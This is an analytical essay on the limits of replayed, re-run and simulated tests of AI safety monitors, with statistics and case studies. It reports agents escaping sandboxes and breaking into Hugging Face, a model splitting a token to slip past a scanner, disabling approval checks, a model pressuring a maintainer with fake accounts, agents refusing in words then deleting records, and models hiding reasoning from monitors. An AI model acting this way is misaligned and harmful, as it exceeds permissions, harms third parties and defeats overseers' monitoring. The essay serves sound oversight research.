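# Evidence from simulated and after-the-fact tests of AI safety measures, and its limits

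## What a retrospective or simulated test can and cannot show

Developers can use retrospective and simulated tests to check whether a safety measure works without waiting for results from live use. A safety measure is anything they add to an AI system, or do to it in training, to make harmful behaviour rarer or less damaging, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a monitor that watches what the system does. In a retrospective test, developers try the measure on failures or data that already existed when they designed or adjusted the measure. In a simulated test, they try it in a constructed or reconstructed setting.

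Suppose a company uses a software agent, an AI model that writes and runs code on its own for hours at a time. Over a year, staff find ten incidents in which the agent did damage by deleting files outside its task or using passwords it had come across. Engineers then build a monitor, a second program that reads the agent's actions and alerts a human reviewer when something looks wrong. The monitor first flags six of the ten incidents. The engineers reword its instructions and lower a threshold until it flags nine. The company then announces, accurately, that its monitor would have caught nine of ten past incidents, but this doesn't show whether the monitor works.

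The engineers tuned the monitor between the first try and the last, meaning that they adjusted its rules and thresholds after seeing how it did on certain cases. Retraining a measure for the same reason also counts as tuning. The engineers could instead have tuned the monitor on six incidents and saved the other four, as held-out cases, for the final test only. The monitor's detection rate, the share of real failures that it flags, is nine in ten. The company gives no false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The detection rate means little without one, because a monitor that flags every session would catch all ten incidents.

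A prospective test, in which the developers fix the measure and how to score it before anyone knows the outcomes, would be stronger evidence. For example, the company could freeze the monitor in January, write down what will count as an incident and as a catch, and look at the results in December. A test can be both prospective and simulated, since the first term describes its timing and the second its setting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied one simulation method retrospectively to three earlier releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series and prospectively to a fourth, freezing their predictions before inspecting the outcomes.

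### Why developers do not simply wait for live results

Serious failures are rare. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts of evaluations, training and other internal work, which found four such incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

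Live evidence about events this rare is slow to gather. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run of trials without a failure should shift a belief. If p is a worrying failure rate and the alternative is half that rate, a clean run of n independent trials multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np/2) for small p. Cutting those odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials when p is one in 100. The same formula gives about 460,000 when p is one in 100,000.

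The invented company has ten incidents a year. If they arrive at random, it would need about five and a half months without an incident to reduce by a factor of ten the odds that the monitor has had no effect rather than halved the rate. Even if the monitor does halve the rate, the chance of going that long without an incident is only one in ten.

The company could speed this up by provoking the agent to misbehave on its live systems, but any damage would then be real. The UK's AI Security Institute did something close to this in July 2026, when it gave models internet access to test their hacking skills under real conditions. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed, but the institute treated the incident as serious and holds that test environments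 must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* calls harm to third parties in testing clearly unacceptable, but acknowledges that realistic tests are hard to run without a real-world environment. Some dangers can hardly be tested live. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a direct test might mean prompting a model to carry out tasks involved in weapons development.

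An unreleased model has no record of use, so its developer has to use evidence from an earlier model or construct it. Williams and colleagues took the first approach. They used conversations that people had held with the previous model and had the new one write the next reply.

### Log replay and re-run

One way to test a monitor on an old incident is to replay the log, feeding the monitor the recorded sequence of the agent's actions unchanged. Suppose the agent read a password file in minute 4, used the password to enter a database in minute 20 and deleted the database in minute 50. During the replay, the monitor raises an alert at minute 20. Up to that point, the replay is very good evidence of how the monitor would have behaved, because the agent really took these actions and, if the log is complete, the monitor sees what it would have seen on the day. After minute 20, the log records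 only what happened without an alert. It can't show whether a reviewer would have stopped the agent or been away, or whether the agent, once shut out of the database, would have looked for the backup copy.

How much of the record stays valid depends on what the measure does. If the alert goes to a human and the agent does not notice, the record is valid until the human steps in, and the company can fairly say that the alert came thirty minutes before the deletion. If the monitor blocks actions by itself, the record can't show what would have happened after the first block, even if that was a mistaken one in minute 2. An agent that knew about the monitor might have behaved differently from the start.

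OpenAI published a result of this type in October 2026, about agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring in place, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the break-in. The replay supports that figure, but it cannot establish that staff would have used the time to stop the agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's own wording as "we believe".

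Researchers on self-driving cars face the same limit when they test driving software by replaying the recorded movements of other road users around a simulated car. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded drives, describes such replays as nearly perfect recreations of the data that quickly diverge once the software chooses a different action from the recorded one. For example, if the software brakes where the human driver did not, the recorded car behind does not slow down in response.

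In a re-run, the engineers restore the situation as it stood before the incident, switch on the monitor and let the agent act again. They can then see whether the agent, once blocked, gives up or tries the backup copy. The result depends on how well they rebuild the setting, and the agent may not repeat its original action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a re-run, though the company calls it a replay. OpenAI put a model back into a small set of environments where it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model may not attempt the same action each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

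That footnote affects how successes should be counted. Suppose the invented company re-runs the database incident twenty times. The agent tries to delete the database in eight runs, and the monitor stops it in six of them, so the monitor's success rate is six out of eight, or 75 per cent. Counting every run that ended without a deletion would give eighteen out of twenty, or 90 per cent, but in twelve of those runs the monitor had nothing to stop. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly proposes that tests in simulated traffic first check whether the intended situation arose, and only then score how the car handled it.

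Errors in the rebuilt setting can also be mistaken for errors by the system being tested. In *RECAST* (2026), the same driving software got different outcomes in the same traffic scenes depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicle. Similarly, in Williams and colleagues' work on language models, the largest forecasting errors came mostly from mismatches between the rebuilt environment and the real one, and much less from changes in what people were asking. Making the surroundings react does not solve this problem, because someone has to model the reactions. In nuPlan, the simulated cars can respond to the software's driving, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025), another driving benchmark, lists unstable or unrealistic reactions among the usual weaknesses of interactive simulation.

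### From a test result to "the measure works"

Concluding that a safety measure works because it flagged nine of ten test cases requires four inferences: that the result will hold for new cases of the same kind, that it will hold for other kinds of failure, that it will hold in live operation, and that the flags or scores will lead to less harm. Developers seldom state these inferences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) criticises system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, for presenting observed behaviour and conclusions about safety while rarely explaining how one supports the other.

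The monitor's nine hits may not carry over to new cases of the same kind, because those incidents shaped the monitor. If the engineers responded to a miss by adding the agent's exact delete command to the monitor's instructions, the monitor will almost certainly flag that incident afterward, but it may miss a later deletion run through a script. Small variations like this have defeated real measures. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. The standard remedy is to test on cases held out from tuning, but four such cases leave a wide margin of error, and they lose their value once engineers see the result and resume tuning. The miss is in some ways more informative than the hits, because a monitor that misses an incident it was tuned on will probably miss the next one like it. A retrospective test can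 therefore provide fairly convincing evidence that a measure is weak.

It is harder to draw conclusions about other kinds of failure, because the ten incidents also determined what the engineers were looking for. If all ten are deletions and misused passwords, catching nine doesn't show whether the monitor would catch an agent that quietly falsifies its test results. The list also contains only incidents that somebody found. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, identified three break-ins but missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth, which the company came across while assembling material for an outside evaluator. A monitor tuned on the incidents people found is likely to miss the same kinds of incidents that the search missed.

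New models can fail in new ways. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they hit a technical restriction. The long-running model in its re-run often kept trying, and when a scanner blocked a login token, it split the token in two so that the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour. The invented company could partly check whether its monitor catches unfamiliar failures by tuning it on the deletions alone and testing it on the passwords. A good result would suggest that the monitor responds to something general, perhaps to the agent exceeding its permissions. The test would still leave out failures that nobody has seen yet, which OpenAI's alignment blog says appear only once models meet the full range of real use.

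The invented monitor's test differed from live operation, even though the incidents happened on the company's own servers. The engineers tested it on complete logs, one at a time, with nobody waiting, while live logs arrive late or with gaps. Differences that look trivial can change results substantially. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of six leading models, found that switching identical test items between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The version that runs live may also differ from the one that passed the test. After restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI kept tuning the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

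In re-runs and simulations, a model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that this recognition has become more common. It does not always lead to safer behaviour in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Replaying the log of an incident from ordinary use avoids the problem, because the agent was not being tested when it acted.

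The company ultimately cares about preventing damage, which a flag cannot do by itself. Medical researchers call a stand-in measurement, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, a surrogate endpoint. Kaur applies their rule that a surrogate supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. For the monitor, preventing damage requires that the alert come in time and that someone act on it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitoring system that reviewed sessions after they had ended, which helps staff learn from a deletion but does not stop it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can exist in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to intervene.

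The missing false-alarm rate matters here. If the agent runs 2,000 sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, reviewers get about 14,600 false alerts a year and, at the old rate of incidents, nine true ones. Roughly one alert in 1,600 is real, and a tired reviewer may well dismiss it. Incidents also differ in severity. If the one the monitor misses is the deleted customer database, the nine it catches might account for only a small part of the year's losses.

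To find out whether harm has fallen, the company would have to compare damage with and without the monitor, for example by switching it on for half of its teams first. Few such comparisons have been published. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting.

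## A supervision layer that flagged every recorded failure

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a small experiment in which AI agents refused a harmful request in words and then began to carry it out. The authors proposed a supervision layer, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each action before it takes effect. They applied the layer's checks to the logs of failures they had already recorded, and it flagged all of them. They never ran it with a live agent.

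### Seven models and four tasks

The paper tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It calls these models state-of-the-art, but all seven came out in 2023 or 2024 and were old by the time the paper appeared in July 2026. Each model could read and write files and run Python code for up to ten turns. The tests used a temperature of 0, which minimizes randomness in a model's output, so repeated episodes should go much the same way.

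Two of the four tasks posed a dilemma: whether to move a patient up a waiting list to save a child, and whether to inflate a company's profit by 15 per cent to prevent bankruptcy. The third was a plainly malicious request to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the fourth was a harmless request for the average profit in a spreadsheet. The test environment labelled destructive code but did not block it, so the researchers could see how far each agent would go. In one version the agent planned briefly and then acted, and in another it first reflected on the ethics of the request. The results tables cover only the version without reflection.

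For each episode, a scoring program used fixed rules and text patterns to mark separately whether the agent refused in words and whether it held back from unsafe actions. On the malicious task, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 refused but acted anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 refused and held back, while Mistral-7B neither refused nor acted. In one episode, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times and then wrote code to remove the record. The paper calls this pattern safety drift.

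Newer models fail in the same way. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found 219 cases in which a model refused in words but attempted a forbidden tool call, despite instructions to check that each action was authorised. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports that three open-weight models could correctly judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it.

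The pilot can't show how often this happens, because each model attempted the malicious task only once in the reported results. *The A-R Behavioral Space* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), a larger study by the same team, gave each model 30 malicious prompts. DeepSeek's chat model never both refused a prompt and acted on it. Llama 3.1 acted on 3 to 7 per cent of the prompts, depending on the set-up, so it can't have both refused and acted more often than that. These results don't contradict the pilot, because the larger study allowed only two turns of tool use, which leaves less room for drift. Still, someone who had seen only the pilot might have guessed that both models fail this way nearly every time.

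### When the detector and the labels share rules

The proposed layer compares each tool call with what the agent has said it will not do, keeps its own record of progress to detect loops, and can force the agent to stop. To simulate it, Yu and colleagues ran the detection rules from their scoring program on the tool calls in the logs of safety drift. They checked whether the rules would have raised a warning before the first action that changed anything.

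The replay used episodes that the same scoring program had classified as failures because it detected unsafe tool use in them. The simulated layer then applied the scorer's rules to the same calls, so it was almost certain to flag every episode.

The replay left out any failures that the scorer missed. Suppose ten agents tried to delete the record, but six of them overwrote the file in a way that matched none of the scorer's patterns. The replay would include only the other four and show a detection rate of 100 per cent, although the layer's true rate would be 40 per cent. The replay would show the same rate if the scorer had recognised every failure and the layer had caught them all.

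The absence of false alarms may be circular too. The authors counted any tool call against the agent on the malicious task and the dilemmas, but allowed it to read and calculate freely on the harmless task. A live layer would have to detect whether a request was harmful without labels identifying the type of task. The authors do not say whether the simulated layer used such labels. If it did, it passed the harmless episodes partly because its rules for that task were more lenient.

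Yu and colleagues anticipate the charge of circularity. They reply that they identified the failures from observable behaviour before replaying them, so they did not define safety drift by what the detector catches. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they adjusted the list of failures to suit the detector. The episode they describe also supports them, since readers can see that the agent refused and then wrote code to delete the record. But labelling the failures first doesn't make the labels independent when the same rules are used to label failures and to detect them. Yu and colleagues could have obtained independent labels from people who read the logs without knowing the rules, or by checking whether the patient's record survived each episode.

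The replay does provide some evidence about timing. The scorer judged whole episodes afterwards, whereas a supervision layer has to judge each call as it comes. The replay suggests that the logs already contained enough to justify a warning before any damage. The paper claims little more than this when it describes the result as validating a "control-point concept" and not a working enforcement mechanism. It acknowledges that the study is pilot-scale, does not capture variation across repeated runs, assumes accurate logs and ignores agents that try to evade detection. Its conclusion goes further and suggests that many failures persist because enforcement layers are missing. Supporting that would require evidence that agents fail less often when a layer is present.

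A live layer would also have to check whatever the agent tried next, and it could miss an unsafe action on any new attempt. A companion paper, *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), reports that blocking an action does not necessarily stop an agent from proposing further unsafe actions after it has refused.

Researchers can learn something from testing a safety measure that reuses their scoring rules, provided that they actually run the measure. Cartagena and Teixeira used one set of rules both to define forbidden tool calls and to block them while the models worked. They counted how often planted personal data reached a model's reply after a forbidden call. With neutral instructions, blocking cut these leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without it. The test was simulated,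 with artificial tools and data, but blocking could have failed to reduce the leaks.

Cartagena and Teixeira also checked for false alarms in 3,887 harmless runs and found 147, or 3.8 per cent. The rate was zero for Claude and 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek, which tended to call tools more than the task required. Testing only one harmless run per model would probably not have revealed this difference.

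### What four out of four can show

Even with independent labels, the pilot's perfect score would be weak evidence, because it rests on few cases. The authors don't state how many episodes they replayed, only that they replayed all those their results had identified as safety drift. The only results that compare words with actions are for the malicious task without reflection, so they probably replayed the four episodes in which a model refused and acted anyway.

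*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains why the usual error bars fail when every case succeeds. The standard error of an observed success rate r over n cases is √(r(1 − r)/n), which is zero when r is 1. Four successes out of four would therefore appear to establish a detection rate of 100 per cent with no uncertainty.

If the layer's true detection rate is p, it catches four independent failures with probability p⁴. That probability is 0.05 when p = 0.05^(1/4), or about 47 per cent. A layer that catches only 47 per cent of failures would therefore catch all four one time in twenty, so four successes can't rule out a rate that low at the conventional 95 per cent level. The 47 per cent figure is the exact lower bound from a one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious. A Bayesian calculation of the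 kind they recommend, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, gives a lower bound of about 55 per cent.

The same formula works for false alarms. If a measure raises none in n harmless cases, the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases, all handled correctly | Lowest compatible detection rate | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
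| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

Yu and colleagues report no false alarms, but they say so only in their abstract and don't give the number of harmless episodes they checked. If they checked one for each of the seven models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 35 per cent. At that rate, the invented company with 2,000 agent sessions a day would get about 700 false alarms daily.

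In one of the seven harmless episodes, Llama-3.1 failed the profit task by getting stuck repeating the same tool call. The full layer is supposed to stop such loops, so an alert there would have been correct. Leaving that episode out raises the bound to 39 per cent.

All these bounds are optimistic because they assume that the cases are independent and representative of what the layer would encounter in use. The four failures came from four models, but all involved the same request, database and three tools. If the layer's success depends mainly on the task, the four episodes amount to little more than one observation, for which the bound is 5 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that error bars become unreliable when an analyst treats related questions as independent.

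The cases were not a random sample of use either. Few users ask an agent to delete a medical record for fun, and an agent that causes damage in ordinary work may never refuse anything first, in which case a layer that looks for conflicts between words and actions would find none. The bounds account only for random variation within one kind of case. More replays of the same request would tighten them but would not make the sample more representative.

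### Picking the best of many variants

The pilot paper does not report that several versions of the layer were tried, but the researchers chose the threshold for their loop detector, three identical tool calls in a row, from patterns they had seen in their logs. A company that tunes a monitor may try dozens of thresholds and wordings, which can produce a perfect score even when the labels are sound.

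Suppose the invented company's engineers write 20 variants of their monitor, each with a true catch rate of 70 per cent. Each variant has a 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, chance of catching all ten past incidents. If the variants succeed and fail independently, the chance that at least one catches all ten is 1 − (1 − 0.7¹⁰)²⁰, or about 44 per cent, and the chance that at least one catches nine or more is 96 per cent. The company could almost count on announcing that its monitor would have caught at least nine of ten past incidents, but it should expect that monitor to catch only seven of ten in the following year.

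AI companies have selected the best of many variants in practice, though in a contest that judged quality rather than safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies withhold scores they did not like, and Singh and colleagues show that choosing the best result in this way inflates a company's ranking.

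Real variants are rarely independent. Twenty versions of one monitor probably share most of their instructions and miss many of the same incidents. If all 20 behaved identically, the chance of a perfect score would fall back to 2.8 per cent, the same as for a single monitor. If they fell into five groups of four identical variants, the chance would be about 13 per cent.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this effect in 66 programs that classify photographs. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong about 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes had been independent. They argue that this similarity helps explain why researchers could reuse the same test images for years without badly misleading themselves.

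Those researchers also had 50,000 test images. Mania and colleagues estimate that, for k variants chosen without looking at the test cases, the likely gap between measured and true performance is roughly √(log k / n), where n is the number of cases. With 20 variants, the gap is less than one percentage point for 50,000 images and about 55 points for ten incidents. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, but it shows why the results with photographs offer little reassurance to a company with ten incidents. The gap can be even larger if engineers study each miss before writing the next variant, because they can then fit the variant to the test cases deliberately rather than by chance.

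Held-out cases remove this bias. A variant that caught all ten old incidents by luck will catch seven of ten fresh ones on average. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a held-out score is valid as long as the tested program is independent of the held-out data. The program is no longer independent when people try many versions on those data and report the best. If the engineers tested all 20 variants on the ten fresh incidents, they would again have a 44 per cent chance of finding one that caught all ten.

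Dwork and colleagues also devised a way to reuse held-out data safely by revealing very little about them. If the score on the tuning cases roughly matches the held-out score, the analyst learns only that they match. Otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added. The guarantee depends on the number of held-out cases, so the method would do little for a company with only four such cases.

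### Hindsight in a survey of 52 incidents

Hindsight can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is when nobody runs a detector. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 public incidents involving AI agents and language models, from March 2016 to January 2026. For each one, they asked whether controls around the model, such as permission checks, output filters or a sealed-off environment, could have prevented it. They coded 40 incidents as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They attributed the remaining one, which involved Meta's CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals.

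This exercise is even easier to pass than the pilot's replay, because no one has to commit to a particular set of controls. Once an agent has deleted a database, it is easy to think of a permission check that would have stopped it. The same check might also block thousands of legitimate changes, but a list of incidents can't be used to count false alarms because it contains no harmless cases. The authors also do not report how often independent coders agreed. They explicitly offer the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each incident. As evidence of a pattern, it is a reasonable guide to which controls deserve a proper test.

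In a separate audit of 32 cases, one of them disputed, Ng and colleagues asked what evidence a system should have required before accepting an AI's claim to have finished a task correctly. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, a lawyer filed a brief with six invented citations, and looking up each one would have exposed them. For faulty code, the required check was usually running the tests. Ng and colleagues state that the required check would have kept the false claim from being accepted, but acknowledge that destructive actions need a barrier before they are carried out.

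Checks that look decisive in hindsight can still fail in use. Ng and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8 per cent of plausible AI-written software fixes failed the developers' full set of tests. In the disputed case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly caused a 13-hour disruption, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. If Amazon is right, the kind of control the survey recommends was already in place and did not work.

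## OpenAI's replays of its own incidents

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI published three claims about how its safeguards would have handled its own past incidents. Its tests had two advantages over the academic pilot. The failures were real, and OpenAI used the safeguards on its own agents or its customers'. But OpenAI gave few figures, and it had adjusted some of the safeguards after studying the same incidents.

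### Re-running past misbehaviour

The July claim is about the long-running model that kept trying to get around technical restrictions. After noticing this behaviour in limited internal use, OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to remember instructions for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

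On July 20, OpenAI reported that when it re-ran some situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions. It judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It did not say how many situations it re-ran, how many times the model tried to misbehave again, or what share of those attempts the safeguards caught. "Considerably more" could therefore mean a rise from two catches in ten to five in ten, or from five in ten to nine in ten.

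OpenAI describes three of the misses. In one, the model started another session with the usual approval checks turned off, although it had no need to. In another, it connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which did no damage only because the command happened to time out. OpenAI doesn't explain how it rated the severity of the misses. If it rated them by outcome, its statement about them is weaker evidence about the monitor than it seems.

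OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in live use in the several weeks since it began restoring access, though a company can report only the failures it can detect. On the day it published this result, its security staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face the week before. The two findings are compatible, because the live result covers internal use of one model and the break-in began in evaluations.

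### What production guardrails would have detected

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, left their isolated environment and looked on the internet for answers to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and took credentials and private data. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on these evaluations, and the company learned what its agents had done about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

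In a technical report on August 26, OpenAI said that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It based this claim on several tests that differed considerably in strength.

One guardrail is a filter that keeps dangerous hacking tasks from reaching the models customers use. OpenAI reports that this filter would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work. That is to be expected, because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, and OpenAI had switched such filters off to measure how well the models could do them. Since the filter would flag the whole evaluation, staff couldn't use it to detect when an agent moved from its assigned target to someone else's servers.

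OpenAI also ran a simulated test on ExploitGym, giving models the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. It found that their tendency to compromise systems outside the task "can drop" to less than one per cent of its previous level. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the rate before or after. If agents had broken out in 20 per cent of runs, and OpenAI had run each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks ten times, a hundredfold reduction would leave about 18 runs with a break-out. In July the agents shared discoveries with one another, so even a few that broke out could have helped many others.

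In the remaining test, OpenAI replayed some logs of the incident through its auto-review system. This system uses another model to check actions that need special permission before they take effect, and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each log.

A system that catches most dangerous actions may be good enough to alert staff but not to stop all of those actions. Suppose auto-review has a 90 per cent chance of catching each dangerous action, independently of the others, and an agent attempts 20 of them. Auto-review will almost certainly flag at least one. But if being blocked does not change what the agent tries next, the chance that at least one action gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

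### An alert after 30 minutes

The August report also covers chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI said its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gave more exact figures on October 29. When OpenAI replayed the logs through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

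The replay is good evidence of how long the system takes to raise a first alert on this record, because the monitors work alongside the agents without holding them up. It is less clear when OpenAI started the clock. Its August report gives these times:

| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours since the first event |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet | July 8, 00:06 | 0 |
| Agents run code in an application that a customer hosts on Modal, a cloud company | July 9, 08:30 | 32 |
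| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | July 11, 04:38 | 77 |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | 88 |

An alert half an hour after the agents reached the internet would have come about 76 hours before Hugging Face's first loss, so "more than 30 hours" would be an odd understatement. OpenAI may have counted from the night of July 9, when an agent that had broken out of its sandbox got onto the internet, which fits the 30 hours better. But agents had already run code in the Modal customer's application by then. If OpenAI did count from that night, its belief that staff could have stepped in "well before our models were able to access external services," which The Tribune quotes, would be wrong about that application.

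### Whether staff would have acted

OpenAI's staff received several real warnings that summer, and their responses are better evidence of how they would have handled another warning than the replay is. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent had internet access it should not have had. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another alert followed on July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service. Staff took the service offline and closed the holes they had found. They resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

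OpenAI shut ExploitGym down completely only after an alert on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a central system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff are therefore more likely to act in time than they were in June. A log replay can't measure how much more likely, but OpenAI could find out with unannounced drills.

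False alarms also limit how quickly staff respond to alerts. In August OpenAI said that the most severe alerts would page staff at any hour. By October, according to Diario TI, it had found that it could not page staff around the clock for every kind of work because of false alarms. Only alerts about frontier training, the training of its most advanced models, could page staff at night. OpenAI had turned pages off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and restricted them to working hours for everything else.

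If evaluations such as ExploitGym fall under the working-hours rule, the value of a 30-hour warning depends on the day of the week. An alert at 10 p.m. on Thursday, July 9, would have waited 11 hours until someone arrived at 9 a.m. on Friday, leaving 19 hours to act before the break-in. The same alert on Friday night would have waited 59 hours, until Monday morning, more than a day after the break-in.

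OpenAI has not published the system's false-alarm rate. The paging rules are indirect evidence that false alarms are frequent enough to be a burden. Replaying one incident could not have shown this.

### How far OpenAI tuned the system on this incident

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall (detection rate) on the types of behaviour that occurred in the incident. It made these improvements while searching old training and evaluation records for similar behaviour. It does not say whether the system it replayed in October included them.

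They probably did, and OpenAI would have been careless to leave them out. But this makes the Hugging Face incident a tuning case rather than a held-out one, so a success was to be expected. OpenAI could have learned more by replaying the incident with its monitors exactly as they stood on July 1, to see whether switching them on would have been enough or whether the later improvements were also needed.

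Other incidents may also be harder to spot, because these agents were remarkably open in their written reasoning. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on. Misbehavior is easy to detect when the reasoning describes it this plainly. OpenAI acknowledges that its more advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, so a monitor may find less evidence in the reasoning of the next model that misbehaves.

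In another test, OpenAI compared monitors built on three related models, and the one using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than the other two. According to Diario TI, OpenAI conceded that this lead came partly from optimising the monitor's instructions for Sol.

### A live detection in September

In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the connection within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier training for 11 days to strengthen its containment.

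This result is stronger evidence than the replay because OpenAI had put the monitors in place before anyone knew what the model would do, and because it includes the actual human response, which a replay has to assume. It is not a full prospective test, because OpenAI did not announce beforehand what it would count as a success. The case also resembled the one OpenAI had spent the previous two months preparing for, and it arose in frontier training, the only work for which alerts can wake someone at night. The result therefore supports the claim that the system catches new escapes to the internet in training, but it doesn't show how the system handles sabotage, or an escape during an evaluation on a weekend.

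One catch in one attempt is weak evidence about the detection rate. By the calculation applied to the pilot, it is compatible with a rate as low as 5 per cent. But someone who had thought it equally likely that the monitors catch 90 per cent of escapes or only 30 per cent should now favour the higher figure by three to one.

Even that shift assumes that someone would also have discovered a missed escape. If nobody discovered the misses, OpenAI would see a perfect record however many escapes were missed. Some misses are discovered, as when Hugging Face found the July intrusion itself and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But an escape that harms nobody outside the company might never be noticed.

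### Estimating missed cases from a random sample

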